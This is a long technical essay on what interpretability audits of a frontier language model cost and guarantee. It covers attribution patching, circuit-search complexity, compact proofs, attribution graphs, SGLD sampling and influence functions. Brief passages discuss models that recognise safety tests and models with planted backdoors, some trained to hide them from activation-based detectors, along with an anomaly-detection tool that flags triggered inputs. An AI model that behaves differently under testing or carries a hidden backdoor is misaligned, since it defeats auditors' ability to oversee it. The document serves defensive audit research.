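In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate the largest term that attribution patching drops for a component, ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*. They prove that the remaining error is at most *L*‖*δ*‖³/6, where *L* limits how fast the curvature changes between the two activation values. An auditor could rely on this bound if she knew *L*, but Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points between the two values. The resulting bound held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B, so it can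 help an auditor decide what to recheck, but she can't treat it as a guarantee.

The correction also takes a forward pass and two backward passes. An auditor who has to compute it one component at a time would do better to patch the component, which takes a single forward pass and leaves no error. Zhang and Wang's finding about the source of the error may be more useful. They measured 2 to 66 times as much curvature in the full network as at the component itself, with almost no correlation between the two. Recomputing only the nearest softmax, as Kramár and colleagues do, therefore doesn't remove errors from later layers.

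### Why exact tests can still miss a mechanism

Suppose two heads copy the name of the city, and either one is enough for the right answer. Patching one has no effect because the other still copies the name, so both get a score of zero, even from exact measurements. An auditor can catch such backups only by patching components together. Testing all 50 million pairs of the 10,000 heads on one prompt and its counterpart would cost $69,000, and testing all 167 billion triples would cost $231 million.

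A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined whether a more efficient search could avoid this explosion. They studied multi-layer perceptrons (networks made only of feed-forward layers) and classified questions about circuits by how fast the work of answering them grows with the size of the network.

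| Task | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that reproduces the output on its own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose patching produces a target output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Confirm that removing any *k* neurons from a chosen set leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open problem |

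A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no, but confirming a yes may require going through all the possibilities. With the backup heads, for example, finding one pair of heads whose joint removal changes the answer proves that the behaviour depends on them, but it is harder to confirm that no such pair or larger group exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching through all inputs.

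Adolfi and colleagues also prove that finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is intractable, even in shallow networks. But checking for backups is feasible if the auditor considers only a small set of neurons, because the computation required grows steeply only with the size of that set.

These are worst-case results. They don't show that any particular trained model is hard to analyse, and Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far points the other way. The results also don't prevent an auditor from testing an already proposed circuit on prompts she has chosen. But they make it very unlikely that a fast search could come with a guarantee for every network. When a fast program returns a circuit, the auditor has no grounds to assume that it is the smallest or the only one.

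Existing fast programs deliver roughly what the last row of the table describes. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) count the tests needed to find circuits that meet different standards. A binary search finds a circuit with at least one indispensable component. For 10,000 heads, this takes about 14 tests, or 2 cents if each test is one forward pass. Finding a circuit in which every head is indispensable can take on the order of 100 million tests, or $139,000. Even that circuit may contain parts that do nothing useful. If two heads cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working.

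### Turning an explanation into a proof

All of these tests use particular prompts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted a stronger result, a mathematical proof of a model's minimum accuracy over all its inputs. They aimed to shorten the proof by using an explanation of the mechanism. They trained 151 tiny models, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

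The simplest proof runs the model on all 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. They proved that if a model of this design is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more mixed inputs that combine them. This reduces the number of cases to check from 64^4 to the order of 64^3. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume the worst case for everything the approximations leave out.

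| Proof | Compute (FLOP) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking triples of numbers as well | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2^21, about 2 million | 34.9% |

Moving from the first row to the second reduces compute by a factor of four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Moving to the third row reduces compute by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Some of the 102 proof strategies the team tried guaranteed practically nothing.

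The method suits auditing because a mistaken explanation can't lead to a false guarantee. If the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism, the guaranteed accuracy is low, but the guarantee still holds. A regulator could therefore accept a developer's proof without trusting the developer's account of how the model works.

Proving a finding by running every input is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, covering just the three-token prompts would take the reference model about 24 times its training compute. A shorter proof needs an explanation of how the network works, but some of what a network computes looks like noise even to people who understand the rest. Suppose each of 100 layers adds an unexplained error of 1% of the signal. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to about 10%. Unless the researchers can show that the directions are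 unrelated, their proof has to allow for all the errors pointing the same way, which would add up to 100% and make the guarantee worthless.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call compounding structureless errors, even in a one-layer model. When they approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. One solution they suggest is to replace worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would no longer give a strict guarantee.

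More recent work proves narrower statements. Hadad and colleagues use neural-network verifiers, programs that calculate guaranteed limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. They feed the same image to a circuit and to the full model, and certify that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance for every image within a small distance of the original. They can also certify that the circuit works for a range of values in the rest of the network, rather than only the few values a researcher patched in. Circuits they found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the model after tiny changes to the image. But every test in their search requires running the verifier, which can take a lot of compute, and they experimented only on standard vision models. Small numerical changes are also a more natural concern for images than for text, where an auditor worries about changes in wording.

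*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for certifying that a circuit would stay the same if somebody edited a limited number of examples in the dataset used to find it. The method randomly deletes examples from that dataset and leaves a component undecided if the results for it are too inconsistent. The guarantee would make it harder for a developer to influence an audit by adding a few convenient examples. It doesn't establish that the circuit is correct, since a search can return the same wrong answer every time.

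### What Anthropic's attribution graphs explain

For large language models, researchers still depend on hypotheses and experiments. The most ambitious example is the attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues build for a single prompt. They replace the model's feed-forward blocks with the features of a cross-layer transcoder and hold the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. They add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations, to make up the difference. With these parts fixed, each feature's input is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and one backward pass per active feature is enough to calculate them.

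Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token. At that rate, a full graph for a 1,000-token prompt on the reference model would take 235,000 backward passes and cost up to about $650. The researchers sometimes avoid most of this work by starting at the output and tracing back only the most influential features.

The contributions are exact for the substitute model, but the substitute is an imperfect copy of the original. Without the error nodes and the fixed attention weights, the best substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. In the graphs for that model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% to error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models, the effects one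 layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but warn that these cases are a biased sample.

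Some of the failures are on prompts an auditor would care about. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, and they couldn't find the source of the refusal. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified that option, because that step happened in the attention weights, which the method holds fixed.

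The successes are convincing because the researchers tested them on the original model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph suggested that it first works out "Texas". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is activation patching again, applied to groups of features. The researchers note that their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model, so they give most weight to changes in the output.

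As with any feature dictionary, a failed search is inconclusive. When the model wrote rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme in about half the cases. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the word the model was planning.

### Which claims stay exact after a cheap search?

Suppose an auditor wants to know why the reference model refuses a request in one wording and complies in another. She screens every neuron position with attribution patching for 0.6 cents, patches the top 1,024 for $1.42, and finds 30 with large effects. Patching measures these effects exactly, so a worse screening method would have made her miss some of them but would not have made any of her findings false.

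She can test whether one of these neurons matters for requests of this kind in general by patching it on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of prompts, for about $4. If the pairs are new, the average effect is an unbiased estimate, and she can calculate its margin of error. If she includes the pair on which the neuron first stood out, the average will tend to be too large, because she picked the neuron partly for its large effect on that pair.

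She can also test whether the 30 neurons are enough by themselves. She keeps their activations and overwrites those of all the other neurons with values from the other prompt, which takes one more forward pass. She needs this test even if the individual effects are accurate, because accurate effects don't guarantee a circuit that works as a whole. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) give this warning in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, which uses a small number of exact patches to improve the remaining estimates.

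The auditor can't establish that the list is complete. For $9.1 million she could patch every neuron position and rule out any other neuron with a large effect of its own on that pair of prompts. She could still miss groups of neurons that back each other up, and anything the model does only with other wordings. If a developer denies that its model has a mechanism for recognising safety tests, an auditor can disprove this with one successful intervention. If the developer says it has found and removed that mechanism, she can confirm that the parts it found no longer have an effect, but she can't use patching to confirm that there were no others.

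## What does sampling the weights cost, and what does the cheap sampler stop guaranteeing?

In weight-space sampling, unlike in activation patching, the auditor makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much worse its predictions become. The more these changes typically worsen the predictions, the more tightly the data has constrained the weights.

A model's loss, its average prediction error, doesn't reveal whether the model memorised its training data or found a general solution. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a network can reach the same loss either way, though memorising uses a large fraction of its weights and a general solution uses few. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) saw a similar difference among versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained with various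 learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most versions ended with a training loss near zero, but those whose weights had more room to change without raising the loss much did better on new images. Measuring that room might help an auditor predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, or identify when during training a new mechanism formed.

### From a volume to an average loss

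Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of weight settings near the trained weights *w*\* whose loss is at most *ε* above the loss at *w*\*. As *ε* shrinks towards zero, this volume follows a law:

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* *ε*^*λ* (−log *ε*)^(*m* − 1)

The exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient, and *m* is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two weights. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², then *λ* = 1, and shrinking the tolerance a hundredfold leaves a hundredth of the area. If the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, then *λ* = 1/4, and about a third of the area remains, because the area shrinks more slowly when *λ* is lower.

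If the loss curved upward like a bowl in every direction around its minimum, *λ* would be *d*/2, where *d* is the number of weights, or 200 billion for a model with 400 billion weights. Neural networks have a lower *λ* because many changes to their weights cancel out, and researchers call such models degenerate. For example, when two weights affect the output only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the pair contributes 1/2 to *λ* instead of 1.

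The only known way to calculate *λ* exactly comes from algebraic geometry and is intractable for most networks, so researchers estimate it. They draw weight settings from a distribution called the tempered posterior:

*p*(*w*) ∝ exp(−*nβL*_n(*w*) − (*γ*/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²)

Here *L*_n is the loss on the *n* training examples, and the first term favours settings that fit them well. The inverse temperature *β* controls how strongly fit counts, and a lower value tolerates worse settings. The second term keeps the samples near *w*\*, more tightly for larger *γ*. The estimate is then

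*λ̂* = *nβ* × (average of *L*_n over the samples − *L*_n(*w*\*))

Suppose a model is trained on a million examples and *β* is 1/ln(1,000,000), so *nβ* is about 72,400. If the loss is 1.800 at the trained weights and averages 1.812 over the samples, the estimate is 869.

Sumio Watanabe, who developed the underlying theory, proved in 2013 that this kind of estimator is asymptotically unbiased when *β* is proportional to 1/log *n*, meaning that its average error approaches zero as the number of examples grows. The theorem assumes that the samples come from the posterior, that *w*\* minimises the loss on the whole population of possible data, and that the samples stay inside a bounded neighbourhood. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, acknowledge that the usual estimator already departs from the last condition, because the *γ* term discourages distant settings without excluding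 them.

Even with perfect sampling, this theorem wouldn't give an auditor an error bound. Its limit is in the amount of data, which is fixed for a finished model, so she can't get closer to it by using more compute.

### The cheap step and the exact step

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at the trained weights and repeats one small update:

Δ*w* = (*ε*/2) × [−(*nβ*/*m*) Σ∇*ℓ*_i(*w*) + *γ*(*w*\* − *w*)] + √*ε* × *η*

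Here *ε* is the step size and *m* is the number of training examples in a batch. Each ∇*ℓ*_i is the gradient of the loss on one example, so the first term moves the weights towards a better fit. The factor *n*/*m* scales the batch up to the size of the full dataset. The second term pulls the weights back towards *w*\*, more strongly the further away they are. The last term adds random noise *η*, a fresh draw from a normal distribution for each weight. Without this noise, the weights would settle at a minimum.

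If the steps were infinitely small and the gradients exact, a long enough chain of them would visit weight settings in proportion to *p*(*w*). Real steps overshoot a little, and the errors don't average out. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm corrects this by treating each step as a proposal. It moves from *w* to *w*′ with probability

min(1, [*p*(*w*′) *q*(*w*|*w*′)] / [*p*(*w*) *q*(*w*′|*w*)])

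where *q*(*w*′|*w*) is the probability density of proposing *w*′ from *w*. If it rejects the proposal, it stays put and counts the old setting again. With this correction the chain converges to exactly *p*(*w*), so the sampling error vanishes as the chain gets longer.

The ratio *p*(*w*′)/*p*(*w*) depends on the difference in loss over the whole dataset. For the reference model, computing the loss once takes a forward pass over all 40 trillion tokens, so a single accept-or-reject decision costs $56 million. The proposal also needs the gradient over the whole dataset, which raises the cost of the step to $167 million, the same as the unrounded cost of the training run.

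| Item | Tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One SGLD step | 131,072 | $0.55 |
| SGLD estimate, 4 chains of 500 steps | 262 million | $1,100 |
| One SGLD chain of 50,000 steps | 6.6 billion | $27,000 |
| One accept-or-reject decision | 40 trillion, forward only | $56 million |
| One Metropolis-adjusted Langevin step | 40 trillion | $167 million |
| 2,000 such steps | 80,000 trillion | $333 billion |

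The SGLD estimate needs no separate measurement of the loss, because Lau and colleagues reuse the forward passes that produce the gradients.

An auditor could make the exact step affordable by defining the posterior on a random subsample of, say, 100 million tokens. Each step would then cost $417, and 2,000 steps about $830,000. But this would change the posterior. If each token counts as an example, the 1/log *n* rule gives an *nβ* of 1.3 trillion for the full dataset and 5.4 million for the subsample. The new posterior would therefore penalize the same damage to the model's predictions about 235,000 times less, and the samples would stray much further from the trained weights.

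She could keep *nβ* at 1.3 trillion, but 400 billion weights can fit the quirks of 100 million tokens. The sampler would probably find settings with a lower loss on the subsample than the trained weights have, and the estimate could turn negative, which *λ* never is. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) avoids this by measuring how far the changed model's predictions diverge from the original model's. The trained weights are then the minimum by construction, whatever text the auditor uses. The estimate still describes the geometry for that text alone, so a behaviour that the subsample never triggers may not affect it.

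### What SGLD gives up

Without the accept-or-reject decision, the sampler keeps steps that are too long. Suppose the pull towards a minimum at 0 equals the cube of the distance, and each step moves a weight by 0.01 times that pull. A weight at 5 moves closer, to 3.75, but a weight at 20 jumps to −60, then to 2,100, and keeps moving further away. The adjusted sampler would almost certainly have rejected the first jump.

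Hitchcock and Hoogland reviewed the proofs that SGLD converges and found that they require a limit on how fast gradients can grow. They then proved that this condition fails for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices, and they think it is unlikely to hold for degenerate models in general. So no known theorem guarantees that SGLD samples from the right distribution around a language model's weights, even with unlimited steps.

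The batches add noise on top of *η*. The sampler behaves as if the temperature were higher, by an amount that depends on the batch size, the step size and how much the gradients vary from text to text. Smaller steps reduce this effect, but the chain then needs more of them to travel as far.

The chains also tend to be short. A chain that starts at *w*\* and stops after 500 steps may not have time to spread out, which would make the estimate too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland used 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%, for networks with at most about 100 million weights. A 50,000-step chain on the reference model costs $27,000, so this is the easiest of the problems to fix with money.

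The temperature matters more. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sampler for a different purpose and treats *nβ* as a setting to tune. Its values for language models range from 30 to 2,000, while the theoretical value for the reference model is 1.3 trillion.

Ji and colleagues give a formula for what this does to an estimate. If the loss is bowl-shaped and has curvature *μ*_i in direction *i*, perfect sampling gives

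*λ̂* = ½ Σ *x*_i/(1 + *x*_i), with *x*_i = *nβμ*_i/*γ*

A direction with a large *x*_i adds one half to the estimate, and a nearly flat direction adds almost nothing. The estimate is therefore a count of the directions that curve more than *γ*/(*nβ*), a threshold the auditor sets when she picks the temperature and *γ*. Ji and colleagues found no clear gap between steep and flat directions in the components of the open model Pythia-1B, so the choice of threshold matters. As *nβ*/*γ* rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the count grew roughly as the 0.6 power of that ratio. Two auditors whose settings differ by a factor of 100 would report counts that differ by a factor of about 16, even without sampling error.

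### Tests against known answers

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted sampler on a network of about 800 weights, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two estimates agreed almost exactly at every dataset size, and SGLD was far faster on the larger datasets. This is good evidence that using batches and omitting the Metropolis correction can be harmless. However, both samplers took very small steps, so the adjusted sampler probably rejected few proposals anyway. Nobody can run the same comparison on a large model, either.

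Deep linear networks allow a test at larger scale, because mathematicians have worked out their true *λ*. Furman and Lau reported that SGLD recovered the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million weights. But the theory they used gives the lowest *λ* among all the best weight settings, and they measured *λ* at randomly chosen ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that such a comparison tests the estimate only against a lower bound.

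Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark uses settings with exactly known values. They tested five samplers and compared highly degenerate settings with more typical ones in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

| Sampler | Difference from SGLD | Most degenerate settings | More typical settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | None | Underestimates *λ* | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | Adapts the step size for each weight | At most a mild overestimate | Consistently overestimates |
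| AdamSGLD | Adapts step sizes and adds momentum | At most a mild overestimate | Consistently overestimates |
| SGHMC | Adds momentum | Accurate, but noisier | Accurate |
| SGNHT | Adds momentum and regulates the noise | Accurate, but noisier | Accurate |

They have no explanation for the overestimates. An auditor can't correct for these biases, because she would need to know how degenerate her model is, which is what she is trying to measure.

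The benchmark goes up to 100 million weights in its most degenerate settings, where the two adaptive samplers did best. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but many of the plain SGLD runs broke down numerically at those step sizes. When a language model has no known answer to compare against, an auditor can't tell which step size is right.

The samplers also differ in how they fail. When Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated *λ* for single attention heads in a small language model, RMSPropSGLD returned error values if the step was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong number without obvious warning. This is a strong reason to prefer RMSPropSGLD for an audit, despite its bias.

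Success on deep linear networks may not carry over to other models. Hitchcock and Hoogland caution that these networks don't show every kind of degeneracy.

### What happens in real language models

Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent way to check the SGLD estimate on models whose true *λ* is unknown. Their theory predicts that a model with a low *λ* should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights. For each training checkpoint of several Pythia models, they found the smallest number of evenly spaced values to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, that number rose linearly with the SGLD estimate (*R*² = 0.98). They left the other checkpoints out of the fit, and they still expect the estimates to differ from the true values.

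The SGLD estimate therefore tracks something real. But the same result suggests that an auditor who only wants to follow a model's complexity through training could use the simpler method of doing the rounding herself. A hundred attempts on the reference model, each tested on a million tokens, would cost $139, about an eighth as much as the SGLD estimate.

Ji and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, that SGLD may not measure the neighbourhood of the trained weights at all. In Pythia-1B, standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they raised *γ* enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull towards *w*\*, not the loss. They then sampled weights at random from a region where predictions barely change. In the smaller part of this region, the loss matched a simple bowl shape to within 0.04%, so an auditor could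 describe it from its curvature without running a sampler.

Ji and colleagues found that, beyond curvature, SGLD captures only a trend shared across the whole model, which doesn't identify the role of any one component. Their study covers one model and one artificial task, matching brackets. Their finding is compatible with the rounding result, though. Rounding that raises the loss by 0.5 is also a large disturbance, and two measures of a model's response to large disturbances could agree even if neither is *λ*.

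All of this work is on models far smaller than the reference model.

| Quantity | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *λ*, checked against a true value | Deep linear networks, about 100 million weights | Hitchcock and Hoogland |
| *λ* for single components, with a Metropolis sampler | Pythia-1B | Ji and colleagues |
| Bayesian influence functions | Pythia-2.8B | Kreer and colleagues |
| *λ* for a whole language model | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Urdshals and colleagues |

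In the related work that Ji and colleagues cite, as of November 2026, the largest model sampled with a similar method is a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers) with 9 billion parameters. The reference model has 44 times as many active parameters as this reward model, and 4,000 times as many as the largest network on which anyone has compared an estimate with the true value.

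### Using the same samples to trace an output to its data

The sampler can also help an auditor find which training documents an output depends on. If random changes to the weights that make the model worse at predicting a document also make it worse at answering a question, the document and the answer probably rely on the same weights. A Bayesian influence function measures how strongly the losses on the document and the answer vary together.

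To derive it, give each training example a weight *b*_i in the posterior, so that *p*(*w*) ∝ exp(−Σ*b*_i*ℓ*_i(*w*)), and let *φ*(*w*) be the loss on the answer. Differentiating the average of *φ* with respect to *b*_i, at *b*_i = 1, gives

influence of example *i* on *φ* = −Cov(*ℓ*_i(*w*), *φ*(*w*))

If three samples give losses of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 on the document and 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 on the answer, the covariance is 0.03. The influence is −0.03, so giving the document more weight would lower the loss on the answer.

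The identity is exact for the posterior. Classical influence functions require the inverse of the loss's Hessian, which doesn't exist for a degenerate model unless the researcher adds a correction. Kreer and colleagues show that their method reduces to the classical one, with that correction, when the loss is close to bowl-shaped.

The cost depends on the number of candidate documents, because the auditor must measure the loss on each one at every sampled setting. With 2,000 samples from the reference model, measuring the loss on a 1,000-token document or answer costs $2.78. Checking 400 candidates costs $1,100, about as much as producing the samples, while retraining the model once without each of them would cost about $70 billion. But checking a million candidates costs $2.8 million, and checking the entire training set would cost $111 billion, so the auditor needs another way to draw up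 a shortlist.

Kreer and colleagues tested the predictions by retraining models on random subsets of their data. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its predicted losses and the retrained models' actual losses. On an image classifier with about 2 million weights, their method matched EK-FAC, a leading approximation of classical influence functions. On a language model with 14 million weights, its best score in a wide search over sampler settings was 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for simply comparing gradients. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling language models and expect better samplers to close it.

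Their largest test, on Pythia-2.8B, wasn't checked by retraining, which would have taken too much compute. The method linked words with their translations ("She" and "elle") and numerals with their spellings ("3" and "three"). This makes the results plausible, but doesn't establish that removing a document would change an answer. In the speed tests, with 400 text sequences and 18 questions, the method ran about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. An auditor who chose it for a frontier model would gain speed, but the method did badly in its only retraining test on a language model.

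Two kinds of error remain even in principle. The exact identity holds for models drawn from the posterior, but a developer would retrain with an ordinary optimiser, which may produce different models. The posterior also depends on the temperature and *γ*, and Kreer and colleagues say that nobody has a rigorous way to choose them.

### When a comparison is enough

Many uses of *λ* require only that the estimates be in the right order. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often each sampler ranked two networks correctly. For the larger networks, the adaptive samplers ranked them correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the others, including steps too small to give accurate values. A bias that affects all the estimates similarly leaves their order unchanged.

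The order is reliable only if the auditor uses the same settings for every model, and even then it can depend on which settings she chose. Suppose model A has 10 steep directions, each with a curvature of 100, and model B has 1,000 gentle ones, each with a curvature of 0.1. By Ji and colleagues' formula, setting *nβ*/*γ* to 0.01 gives estimates of 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Setting it to 100 gives 5 for A and 455 for B. An auditor should therefore repeat any comparison at several settings and distrust an order that changes.

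Comparisons between developers are riskier than comparisons within one training run. In some networks, a developer can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out of it without changing any output. The true *λ* stays the same, but the estimate can change. Furman and Lau found that the estimate is stable if the sampler rescales its steps appropriately for each weight.

The estimate is most promising for tracking changes over training. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite several studies in which shifts in the estimate coincided with qualitative changes in a small model's behaviour. Repeating the SGLD estimate at 100 checkpoints of the reference model would cost about $110,000, provided the developer has kept the checkpoints. An auditor could use a sudden shift to decide which part of training to examine, but would not learn from it what had changed. Estimates for single components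 call for more caution. Ji and colleagues found that changes in a component's curvature tended to accompany changes in its causal effect on the output (a median rank correlation of 0.51), but much of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. In the final model, the rank correlation between the estimates and the components' causal effects was 0.64 for the artificial brackets but only 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

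Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built an audit tool that needs only relative values. It looks for answers that a model produces by an unusual mechanism, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by something in the input. The auditor needs the weights and a small set of trusted examples, but no training data. She samples weight settings and records the loss on the trusted examples and on the model's own answer to a new input. If the two losses don't rise and fall together, the tool flags the input. On language models with planted backdoors, the tool separated triggered inputs from normal ones with a score of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It worked even on models trained to hide the backdoor from methods that inspect activations.

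With 500 trusted examples of 1,000 tokens, this would cost about $2,500 on the reference model, plus $2.78 for each input of that length. The auditor should collect the inputs before sampling, because she would have to run the sampler again for every new batch unless she stored all 2,000 copies of the weights, which would take at least 1.6 petabytes. She can measure the tool's miss rate on planted backdoors, much as she could test a feature dictionary on planted secrets, so she doesn't need SGLD to sample the right distribution.

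## What does it cost to trace behaviour to training data, and what does the score still mean?

An auditor who finds that the reference model gives dangerous advice may want to know which training documents are responsible. The exact measure of one document's influence is its leave-one-out effect, the change in the model's loss on the dangerous answer after retraining without that document. Each retraining run costs $174 million, so checking 100 documents would cost $17.4 billion.

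Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining. The Bayesian version in the previous section samples weights, but most work on language models uses the classical version, which needs only gradients at the final weights.

### From a retraining to a formula

Let *L*(*θ*) be the average loss over *N* training examples, and let *θ*\* be the weights that minimise it. Now give one example *z* a little extra weight *ε*. The new best weights *θ*(*ε*) minimise *L*(*θ*) + *εℓ*(*z*, *θ*), so the gradient there is zero:

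∇*L*(*θ*(*ε*)) + *ε*∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*(*ε*)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, gives

*H* × d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*\*) = 0, so d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*(*z*, *θ*\*)

where *H* is the Hessian of *L*. Removing the example means setting *ε* to −1/*N*. By the chain rule, the loss on a query *q*, such as the dangerous answer, should then rise by

(1/*N*) × ∇*ℓ*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*)

The influence score is this product of query gradient, inverse Hessian and training gradient, usually without the 1/*N*.

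Suppose a model with a single weight is trained to predict 1, 2, 3 and 6, with half the squared error as its loss. The best weight is the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For a query whose right answer is 5, the gradient is 3 − 5 = −2. For the training example 6, it is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will raise the query loss by (−2 × −3)/4 = 1.5. Retraining without the 6 gives a weight of 2, which raises the query loss by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5.

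The prediction is too low because the derivation assumes an infinitesimal change, and the 6 was a quarter of the data. This error would be tiny for the reference model, where a single document would be one of 20 billion if the 40 trillion training tokens came in documents of 2,000 tokens each. The derivation also assumes that training has converged to a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, since otherwise *H* may have no inverse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate both conditions. Developers rarely train to convergence, and the loss surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The reference model's Hessian would also have 1.6 × 10^23 entries, far too many to store.

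### What the damped formula estimates

The usual fix replaces *H* with the Gauss-Newton matrix *G*, which an auditor can estimate from gradients. *G* keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, but drops the part that comes from the outputs' own curvature in the weights. The curvature in *G* is never negative, but it can be zero in some directions, so researchers add a small constant *λ*, called damping, in every direction to ensure that the inverse exists.

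Damping changes the answer most in the flattest directions. Where the curvature is 0.0001, the undamped formula multiplies a gradient by 10,000, and damping with *λ* = 0.01 reduces that factor to 99. The previous section described how many such directions a neural network has.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that influence functions match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. They rely on a 2022 analysis led by Juhan Bae, which found that the damped version instead approximates what Bae calls the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the finished model would change if one document counted slightly more in the training objective, with penalties for moving the weights and for changing the model's outputs on the rest of the training data.

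The score can differ greatly from the effect of retraining without a document. An early document might start the model developing a mechanism that later documents strengthen. Retraining without that document could produce a different mechanism, while nudging the finished model to discount it would barely change the model's behaviour. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores not to capture such events, including the formation of complex circuits. They checked that their approximation matches Bae's function, but left open how well that function describes training.

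### Making the formula affordable

Some methods save compute without losing accuracy. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, a document's gradient is the sum, over its tokens, of the product of two lists of numbers. Software can compare two documents using these short lists, without computing the full gradients. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that uses either the lists or the full gradients for each layer, depending on which takes fewer operations. On one GPT-2 task, it ran the EK-FAC method in 17 seconds, while a rival library took 171 seconds and was about as accurate.

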